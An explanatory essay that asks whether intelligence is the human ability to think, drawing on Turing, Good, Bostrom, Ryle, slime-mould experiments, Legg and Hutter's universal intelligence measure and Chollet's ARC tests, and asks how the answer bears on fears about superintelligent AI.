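# Is intelligence the human ability to think, and do fears about AI depend on the answer?

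## What does it mean to equate intelligence with the human ability to think?

In everyday English, intelligence is what people show when they learn quickly, reason well and solve problems. Thinking is the mental activity of reasoning, judging, imagining and deliberating, which people can do well or badly. Speakers often use the two words interchangeably, which does little harm when they are talking only about people but matters more when they are talking about computers. Since about 1950, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have warned that machines could become more intelligent than people, and that humanity might then lose control of its own future. Some critics reply that this warning depends on equating intelligence with the human ability to think, and that if the two are not the same, there is much less to fear.

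### Three readings and a chess program

Equating intelligence with the human ability to think can mean at least three things. One is that intelligence and human thinking are identical, as water and H2O are. A machine could then be intelligent only by doing what happens in us when we think, and any human thinking, however muddled, would be an exercise of intelligence.

The claim is weaker if it only states a requirement. Nothing is intelligent unless it thinks as we do, but thinking need not be enough, since a person can think stupidly. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends something close to this in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Maudlin argues that we start from what we do in certain cases and credit others with intelligence when we have good reason to believe that they are doing something suitably similar. For Maudlin,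 matching our answers is not sufficient, because a gigantic table with a stored reply for every possible question could do that, and the credit would belong to the people who filled it in.

The third reading uses human thinking only as a standard of performance. Anything that meets the standard counts as intelligent, whatever happens inside it. Horsepower similarly compares an engine's power with a horse's without implying that the two work the same way.

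Chess shows that playing well is different from thinking as a human does. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through millions of positions a second. A human player looks at a tiny fraction of that number and relies on trained judgement to pick them. A human beginner can think hard for ten minutes and still give away the queen.

On the identity reading, the beginner exercised intelligence over that move and Deep Blue never did, because only the beginner was engaged in human thinking. The requirement reading also rules out Deep Blue, because it chose its moves so differently from a person, but it allows us to call the beginner's move unintelligent. On the yardstick reading, Deep Blue was more intelligent at chess than any human, including the beginner, because it played better than the best human player. Erler and Müller (2025), in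 *AI as IA*, use this third reading when they list Deep Blue as a "domain-specific" superintelligence, one that far surpasses people in a single field and is useless outside it. They also list AlphaZero, Google's later program for Go, chess and shogi, and remark that Deep Blue was the narrower of the two.

People also sometimes switch between readings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, mention a suggestion that a skill stops counting as intelligent once a machine has it. Their example is chess, which was considered the height of intelligence until Deep Blue won. When someone changes their mind this way, that alone doesn't show whether they moved from the yardstick (good chess is a sign of intelligence) to the requirement (but not if it's done that way), or simply learned that chess was a poor test.

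### How the words became joined

Much of the modern argument goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaced it with a party game. He wrote that answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. Later in the paper, he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

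The imitation game has three players. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the woman. They reply in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although insisting that she is the woman won't help much, since the man can write the same. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's replacement question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the simpler version that later became famous as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

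Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer could play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a human after five minutes of questioning. Large language models, AI systems trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks, have since passed some versions of this test.

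Turing's imitation game doesn't fit the yardstick reading, with the human player as the standard, because it rewards resemblance to a person rather than good performance. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would expose it. A machine can therefore lose the game by being better than a person, and an engineer who wanted the most capable machine possible would be foolish to train it for this contest.

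Turing did not hold that a machine must think as we do, either. He raised the objection to his own game that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily. Success would count in a machine's favour, but failure would prove little, since a machine might think in its own way and still be unable to pass for human.

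What the paper hardly discusses is intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points this out in another comment at Daily Nous, and the text bears Easwaran out. After the title, the word "intelligence" occurs exactly once, and there it belongs to a human being. Turing is comparing the search for a good learning machine with evolution, and he expects the experimenter, "by the exercise of intelligence", to get there faster than natural selection would. "Intelligent" also occurs once, in a remark that intelligent behaviour presumably departs a little from the complete discipline of computation, though not so far as to become random or to go round in pointless loops. That remark at least concerns machines, but it is a long way from a definition. ("Intellectual" turns up more often, as in Turing's hope that machines will eventually compete with us in "all purely intellectual fields".)

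Turing's 1950 paper has "intelligence" in its title, opens with a question about thinking, and proposes a game that tests whether a machine can pass for a person. Copeland notes in *The Essential Turing* (2004) that an earlier Turing report, *Intelligent Machinery*, closes with a restricted form of the same test. Later readers treated intelligence, thinking and passing for a person as the same thing. A 2016 essay in Slate describes a machine that passes the test as "adjudged intelligent", then criticizes the test's popularity for encouraging the comfortable illusion that human intelligence is a good measure of intelligence in general. That criticism may be fair to the test's reputation, but it is less fair to Turing, who offered the game as a substitute for a question about thinking and expressly allowed for machines that think differently from people.

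The name of the research field strengthened the link between intelligence and human thought. In 1955 the American computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote its founding conjecture that we can in principle describe learning "or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to Erler and Müller, the early programme was closely tied to the hope of modelling natural intelligence on a computer and then running the model on different hardware. A good deal of later AI research no longer pursued this, though the field kept its name.

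### The fear of being outdone

Turing also gave the fear one of its first plain statements. On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast his talk *Can digital computers think?*, most of which defends the idea that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Near the end he turned to why people dislike this idea. "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do", he said, and asked where that would leave us. Even if we kept the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might in theory overtake us too, but that we have lived with them for a long time without seeing their intelligence increase much. He considered machines a closer danger, which would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. In another lecture that year, *Intelligent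 Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he was less relaxed about the timing, saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers".

In the BBC sentence, thinking is the activity, and "intelligently" describes how well the machine does it. That fits badly with the identity reading, which would leave the adverb with nothing to add. The sentence does presuppose that the machine thinks, and that we can compare its thinking with ours as better or worse.

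Fourteen years later I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, turned the worry into an argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than we can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Floridi (2016) quotes the whole passage in *Should we be afraid of AI?* as the source of a fear he thinks is misplaced.

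*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins its abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not simply afraid of it. The abstract also proposes that the machine's designers will need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and that "Man" will probably build the machine "in his own image". Good was forecasting that the first machine would have a human-like mind, but he did not make this part of his definition, which mentions only what the machine can do. He declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, would work on.

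The word most people now use is "superintelligence", and its best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in nearly every field, from science to social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom argued that a company or the scientific community does not qualify, although it can do things no individual can, because it is not an intellect and is worse than a single brain at many things. For example, you can't hold a conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he had shortened the definition to an intellect that performs far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Both versions leave open how a superintelligence is built and whether it is conscious. Both also define it by comparison with humans, and Erler and Müller observe that writers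 usually explain superintelligence as "more of the same", that is, more of the general intelligence that humans have.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets a lower standard. It means an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. The term caught on among a minority of researchers who wanted to build general AI directly while most of the field worked on specific problems. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, summarised by Daily Nous, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues start from a definition of this kind and conclude that some existing systems already meet it. They note that a pocket calculator does not, despite being superhuman at arithmetic. Daniel Story, another of the commenters, pointed out that the four warn against judging machines by human peculiarities, yet base their own definition of AGI on what humans can do.

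People can also use the word "intelligence" for a machine's ability to do jobs, without settling what intelligence is. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, thought it unclear what intelligence is and whether it varies along a single dimension. So they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human is. About 170 people answered, roughly a third of those invited. Assuming such machines would one day exist, respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe, at 18 per cent on average. Among the most-cited AI authors the average was 8 per cent. These are old opinions, but they show that people can state the worry about AI, and estimate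 its probability, in terms of the jobs machines can do.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terrible war from which humanity could recover would not qualify. In discussions of AI, the term usually means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This narrower wording avoids the question of whether a machine that replaced us would count as intelligent life from Earth, which depends on what one takes intelligence to be.

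Sceptics have answered fears of superintelligence for about as long as people have voiced them. GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) held that nobody had yet made a system that was "even a little bit intelligent", and that the intelligence Siri, Apple's voice assistant, displays is ours. An essay in Slate argued that much of the alarm comes from imagining a human mind with greater capacity and the same violence and selfishness, and saw no reason why a machine should turn out like that. In general, the critics claim that people who fear superintelligence mistake intelligence for the human ability to think. They say machines either lack this ability or cannot have more of it than we do, because it does not come in amounts. They conclude that correcting the mistake would remove the fear.

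## Is being intelligent the same thing as thinking?

If intelligence were the same thing as human thinking, neither could occur without the other. One clear case of thinking without intelligence, or of intelligence without thinking, would therefore show that they are different. Philosophers and scientists have proposed cases of both kinds, though some are much more convincing than others.

### Thinking badly

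Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, said in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. We use it to judge how well someone performs a cognitive task. Someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking, so thinking and intelligent thinking can't be the same thing. Carson Johnston, in Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, similarly calls the everyday word "a success term".

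Someone who equates intelligence with the ability to think could reply that people can use an ability badly. A short-sighted driver who misreads a road sign is still using her sight. Muddled thinking may likewise be a poor use of intelligence rather than a lack of it.

But this reply doesn't fit the way we compare people. When we call one colleague more intelligent than another, we mean that she is better at thinking, not that she thinks more or that the other can't think. A defender who agrees is now making a different claim, that intelligence is being good at thinking. That claim is more sensible, and Crane's argument doesn't refute it. It is also fairly close to Crane's own view, since Crane applies the word "intelligence" mainly to the part of the mind that reasons and thinks, and denies, for example, that our pain system has any intelligence.

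Being good at thinking may involve more than scoring well on intelligence tests. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has studied thinking errors that people with high scores make about as often as everyone else. One is myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes.

Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, describe an experiment about dangerous cars. The researchers told one group of participants that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the US Department of Transportation was considering whether to recommend a ban on its sale. In this group, 78.4 per cent favoured a ban, and 73.7 per cent thought the car should not be allowed on American streets like other cars. Another group read the same story in reverse, with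 the American Ford Explorer as the dangerous car and Germany considering the ban. Only 51.4 per cent of them wanted Germany to ban it, and 39.2 per cent wanted it off German streets. (The crash statistics were real, and belonged to the Explorer.)

Each participant saw only one version, so the bias can be measured only as a gap between the groups, which was 27 percentage points on the question about the ban and 34.5 on the question about the streets. Some of that gap might come from reluctance to tell another country what to do. Whatever the cause, participants above the median in intelligence showed the gap as much as those below.

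There are two qualifications. First, most of the participants in these studies were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, and a narrow range tends to shrink correlations. Stanovich and his colleagues acknowledge this but point out that several of the correlations they found were zero. Second, intelligence does help when the task tells people to put their opinions aside. In one such task, participants decide whether "Cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. It does follow, and people with higher scores are better at seeing this, because the instructions tell them to assume that the premises are true. But high scorers seem no better at noticing that they should set their beliefs aside when nobody tells them to. The British Psychological Society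 article *What intelligence tests miss* reports that framing effects, anchoring and several other well-known biases are also largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem.

Stanovich uses "intelligence" for what the tests measure and "rationality" for something broader, which includes having suitable goals and fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. In his terms, a highly intelligent person can think badly about cars. Crane would reject this usage because he regards equating intelligence with test performance as a narrow stipulation. In ordinary English, we might just say that a clever person was being stupid about cars. Stanovich's results are therefore better evidence about the tests than about the meaning of "intelligence", but they make it hard to treat a test score as a measure of how well someone thinks in general.

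### Ryle's regress

Intelligence might still be nothing more than being good at thinking, if everything else we do intelligently is intelligent only because of the thinking behind it. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) called this idea the "intellectualist legend" and set out to refute it. According to the legend, a chef must silently recite the recipe before cooking, and a chess player must run through the relevant rules and tactical maxims before making a good move. Every intelligent act would then have two stages, theorising followed by practice.

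Ryle's main objection is that this would make intelligent action impossible:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if intelligent thinking about what to do came before it and steered it.
2. Thinking about what to do is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. That thinking is therefore intelligent only if still earlier intelligent thinking steered it.
4. The earlier thinking needs earlier thinking again, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

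Since people do act intelligently, the supposition in step 1 must be false.

Ryle supports step 2 with the example of a hero about to swim out to save someone. The hero knows thousands of maxims, and he has to think of the one that matters rather than, say, a cooking recipe. Picking out what is relevant is part of thinking sensibly. If he had to think about how to pick it out, he would first have to pick out the considerations relevant to that. Applying a maxim raises the same difficulty, because the maxim is general and he has to fit it to a particular situation. A soldier can agree with every strategic principle of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and still be a poor general.

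Ryle also had simpler evidence. A witty person can make good jokes and recognise bad ones without being able to state rules for doing either. People made sound arguments before Aristotle wrote down the rules of correct reasoning. A boy can learn chess by watching which moves the other players accept, without hearing the rules.

Ryle thought that something could perform well without being intelligent, like a clock that keeps good time or a well-trained circus seal that does its tricks flawlessly. An intelligent agent not only meets a standard but applies it, by being ready to correct its mistakes and build on its successes. Most of us walk along a pavement out of habit, each step a copy of the last. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests footholds, prepares for emergencies and tends not to repeat a mistake. Ryle accepted that the climber is thinking what he is doing, but he took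 this to describe the single activity of walking with care, rather than thinking followed by walking.

Ryle's best-known later opponents, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, answered his regress argument in a joint paper in 2001. They hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. According to Stanley's *Know How* (2011), learning to swim means learning a fact that answers the question "How could you swim?"

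The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the regress as an argument that needs two further assumptions to threaten this view. One is that whenever we do something, we use our knowledge of how to do it. Stanley and Williamson reply that this is plausible only for things we do intentionally. A clown who trips on purpose uses knowledge of how to trip, but someone who accidentally trips over a kerb doesn't. Bringing a fact to mind need not be intentional. A driver who brakes for a red light acts on the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it. She therefore needs no further knowledge of how to think about it, and the regress stops.

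The other assumption is that we can use a piece of knowledge only by contemplating it. The philosopher Carl Ginet had already rejected this in 1975. When you turn the knob and push the door to leave a room, you act on your knowledge that this opens it. You can do this automatically, without putting that knowledge into words, even silently.

Some of Ryle's readers think this reply answers the wrong question. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that Ryle was mainly asking what makes an action intelligent, and that whether know-how consists of facts was a side issue. On this interpretation, Ryle was attacking the idea that our behaviour is neither clever nor stupid in itself and gets its intelligence from a mental cause. Julia Tanney makes a related point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*.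 Saying that the right piece of knowledge is triggered automatically at the right moment doesn't explain why it was the right one.

A psychologist might one day explain the triggering, but that explanation would describe a mechanism, not another act of thinking. Stanley argues that any regress that applies to his view also applies to Ryle's, because if using a fact takes know-how, then using know-how should take more know-how.

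Philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge of facts guides intelligent acts, but both positions count against equating intelligence with thinking. Stanley and Williamson escape the regress by allowing that people can act on what they know without first deliberately thinking about it, so an intelligent act need not follow an episode of thinking.

### Mazes, railways and evolution

Ryle's examples of intelligence all involve people, who could have stopped to reflect even if they didn't. But biologists have described problem solving in an organism that can't reflect. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. It has no brain or central nervous system, yet Beekman (2015) credits it with "rather complex behaviour".

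In *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported that the mould can find the shortest path between two points in a labyrinth. In experiments of this kind, the mould first fills the whole maze, and the researchers then place food at two exits. Photographs of one run in *Intelligent behaviors of amoeboid movement based on complex dynamics of soft matter* show tubes along both routes between the exits four hours after the food was added, and only along the shorter one after eight hours. The mould finds the path by withdrawing from the parts of the maze that don't connect it to food, whereas a rat would try one corridor after another.

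In 2010 Atsushi Tero and colleagues gave the mould a harder problem, with food laid out like the cities around Tokyo, and compared its network with the region's railways. According to Scientific American's *Slime mold validates efficiency of Tokyo rail network*, an efficient network of this kind has a low total length, short average distances between food sources, and the ability to survive an accidental break. These aims conflict. The shortest network that joins a set of points has no loops, so a single cut splits it in two, while every spare link adds length. The mould reached a compromise comparable to the railway's, without any central control.

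One could call this intelligent because we would give a person credit for the same result. It also fits Johnston's working definition of intelligence as the capacity to carry out functions flexibly and adaptively through interaction with an environment. Johnston accepts that very simple organisms have some intelligence under this definition, but admits that the definition may be "too deflationary to be useful" as it stands.

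One argument against calling the mould intelligent is that it may solve the maze by a simple mechanism. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) suggests that interacting cellular rhythms may account for the result. Nakagaki and Yamada, in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, add that the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, in which waves travel through a chemical mixture, may also be able to navigate a maze, and few people would call that mixture intelligent.

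A simple mechanism can't disqualify the mould on its own, though, because brain cells also work by chemistry. Ryle's test is more useful. The researchers measured the length of a route and the qualities of a network, so we know that the mould met a standard, as the clock does, but not whether it would learn from a bad route.

Whether a slime mould thinks depends on how broadly "thinking" is defined. Danón (2026) notes in *Animal Thought* that some philosophers and scientists apply the word to very primitive cognitive processes, while others require reasoning and imagination, or even the capacity to evaluate and correct one's own thoughts. On the broadest definition the mould might qualify, and intelligence could still be the same thing as thinking. But this would hardly help a critic of AI fears, because thinking of that kind would not be distinctively human and would be harder to deny to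 machines.

Natural selection is a stranger case because it isn't an organism. Individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring, and over many generations this can produce an eye or a wing that nobody designed. Pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, remark that we wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, any more than we would call a person intelligent for learning to walk. Instead, they describe "intelligence at the species level", developed through evolution.

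This view has some merit. Ryle credited the seal's tricks to the people responsible for them, and evolutionary history is largely responsible for the pigeon's homing. Selection also retains what works and builds on it, a little as the mountaineer does. But it isn't trying to get anything right. If a variant reduces the number of offspring now, selection can't keep it for its usefulness a thousand generations later. The slime mould at least needs the food, whereas seeing and flying are "problems" only in our description of what happened.

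These cases show that problems can be solved without thought. To conclude from them that intelligence can exist without thought, we must also accept that solving problems is enough for intelligence, and someone who holds the requirement reading will reject that. Crane's and Ryle's arguments are stronger objections to the identity reading because they rely on people whom everyone already agrees can think.

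### Is "intelligent" only a word of praise?

Crane goes further than separating intelligence from thinking. He holds that intelligence has no "deep nature", meaning no hidden nature that we could investigate empirically. If so, AI theorists who hope to discover the general form of intelligence and then program it into a computer are looking for something that doesn't exist. (Crane also concludes that there is no scale of intelligence, and so no superintelligence.)

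This doesn't follow merely from the concept being evaluative. "Healthy" and "good eyesight" are evaluative too, but physiologists can discover what makes a heart healthy, and the shape of the eye helps explain why someone's eyesight is good. A word can praise something and still describe it accurately. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, says that "intelligent" can be a perfectly accurate description of a person, though a more precise word would nearly always be more informative.

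Crane's better argument is that we call many different things intelligent. Some people are poor at mathematical reasoning but understand other people well, and we call that intelligence too. Ryle's list includes "methodical", "prudent", "witty" and "cunning", and Curry points out that a quick-witted aunt may be unobservant and have poor judgment. If these qualities have nothing in common except our approval, a science of intelligence in general would have nothing to study. Similarly, we can explain what makes a good hammer or a good sieve, but we don't expect a general theory of good tools.

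But whether they have nothing in common is a question about people, and we can't answer it by examining the word. For more than a century psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Pothos and Widdows describe attempts to explain such differences between people by how fast they process information, or by how much they can hold in working memory, which stores what we are using at the moment. Crane can reply that the tests cover a narrow range of abilities, and Stanovich's results support that reply. But a common cause behind even a narrow range would be an empirical discovery, and Crane's point about evaluation gives no reason to rule it out in advance.

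Crane himself accepts that it is a real question what human cognitive capacities are. We can ask the same about a machine's capacities without first deciding whether to call them intelligent. Deep Blue could find better chess moves than Kasparov, and it would still have found them if everyone had agreed to call only people intelligent.

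## Can intelligence be defined without reference to human thought?

We can judge whether Deep Blue plays chess well by its results, without asking whether it thinks. Several researchers have tried to define intelligence in a similar way, by what a system achieves or how quickly it learns, so that one definition covers people, dogs and computer programs. Their definitions don't refer to human thought, but it has proved much harder to leave out human decisions about which achievements count.

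### Reward in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They started from what psychologists had written about human intelligence and kept what they considered essential. They were dissatisfied with the psychologist Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", because it only replaces the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking.

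An agent here is anything that acts, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, and an environment is whatever responds to it. Some agents, such as cats, can't understand an explanation of a goal, so Legg and Hutter express goals as rewards, which are numbers the agent receives based on how well it is doing. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If it guesses correctly, it keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best guess is always "one", which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

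Their formula adds up an agent's results over every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate:

score(p) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(p, m)

- p is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- m is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward in response.
- V(p, m) is the total reward that p can expect in m. "Expect" means an average over the possible outcomes, and the total can never exceed 1.
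- K(m) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes m. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program ("print 0 a trillion times"), while a long random string has none much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(m)) is the weight of m in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments.

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A does very well in the simplest one and badly in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the simplest and excellent in the other two.

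| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.1/64, or about 0.239. B's is 0.5/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.195. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, although B does better in two of the three environments.

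Simple environments count for so much partly because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test asks us to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, we answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58. They think an intelligent agent favors simple explanations, and their weights make this strategy succeed on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

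Averages matter because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks you "Yes or No?" about each one. For the first twelve, he gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. It would be sensible to say yes to the thirteenth, but unknown to you, he will shoot you if you do. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. This doesn't count as intelligence under the formula, because that player would lose money in most environments that begin this way.

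Legg and Hutter's measure ranks some familiar cases differently from the yardstick reading. Deep Blue was better at chess than any human, but its score is very low because it can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, repeats the best one and tries something random a tenth of the time would score higher. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether our own score would be "that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

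Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the definition as "non-anthropocentric", meaning that it isn't centred on humans, but acknowledge that turning it into a practical test is difficult. A related test by José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, replaces K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. One of its questions asks for the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. (It is g, because two series alternate, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two.)

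### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, as the length of a recipe depends on whether the cook already knows how to make a white sauce. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer on which we measure program lengths. Suppose we choose one on which the first environment in the table has the longest program and the third has the shortest, so that the values of K are 6, 4 and 2. The agents behave as before and earn the same rewards, but B now scores about 0.289 and A about 0.052, so B counts as much more intelligent.

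The choice of machine matters a great deal in Legg and Hutter's formula, because each one-bit change in K doubles or halves a weight. Mathematicians usually don't worry much about the choice, since any of these machines can imitate any other with a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, and a few extra bits hardly matter for a string that takes a billion to describe. No value of K in the example changed by more than four bits, but a four-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by sixteen.

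*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", some choice of reference machine gives the rule an intelligence score as close to the maximum as we want. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

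The word "subjective" may be too strong for what they proved. They agree that their machines are unnatural, and a definition can be useful even if someone can rig it. Legg and Hutter had already said in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The later paper doesn't refute that expectation. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by looking for machines that other machines can easily imitate, but his method gave no answer. We could instead require a short translation to some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

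### Learning from little

Legg and Hutter don't care how an agent gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block had objected that a gigantic table of stored answers could pass tests of outward behaviour, but Legg and Hutter would call even such a table intelligent if its score were high enough. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees. He thinks that only the process that produces skill is intelligence. A system can be highly skilled because its designers built in the answers, or because it has practised far more than anyone else.

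In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To measure it, we need to know what range of tasks the system can learn, how much they differ from anything it has encountered before, what knowledge it started with and how much practice it had. If two people become equally good at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the first is the more efficient learner, provided neither already knew a similar game. The look-up table has no intelligence by this definition because it learns nothing.

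Legg and Hutter had considered adding efficiency to their definition but decided against it. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to dividing intelligence by brain size or electricity. It is less effective against Chollet, who is mainly concerned with how much experience a learner needs, and Legg and Hutter's own formula favours agents that learn quickly from what they have seen. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more modest doubt, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right, since an experienced doctor who makes a brilliant diagnosis is showing intelligence even if she learned medicine slowly.

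Chollet also devised a test, now in its third version. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must also discover how to win. The paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), mentions data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system might save, but measures efficiency only by the number of actions a player takes to solve a game the first time they play it, compared with a human baseline.

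Machines have improved quickly at these tests. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent and that four teams passed 85 per cent. Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* a system that used an open model and no internet access, and scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics processors.

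OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. By December, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent.

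The gap between setups makes it hard to attribute a score to the model alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories. The standard setup has the advantage of treating every company's model alike. But a person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't consider the result a fair measure of their intelligence.

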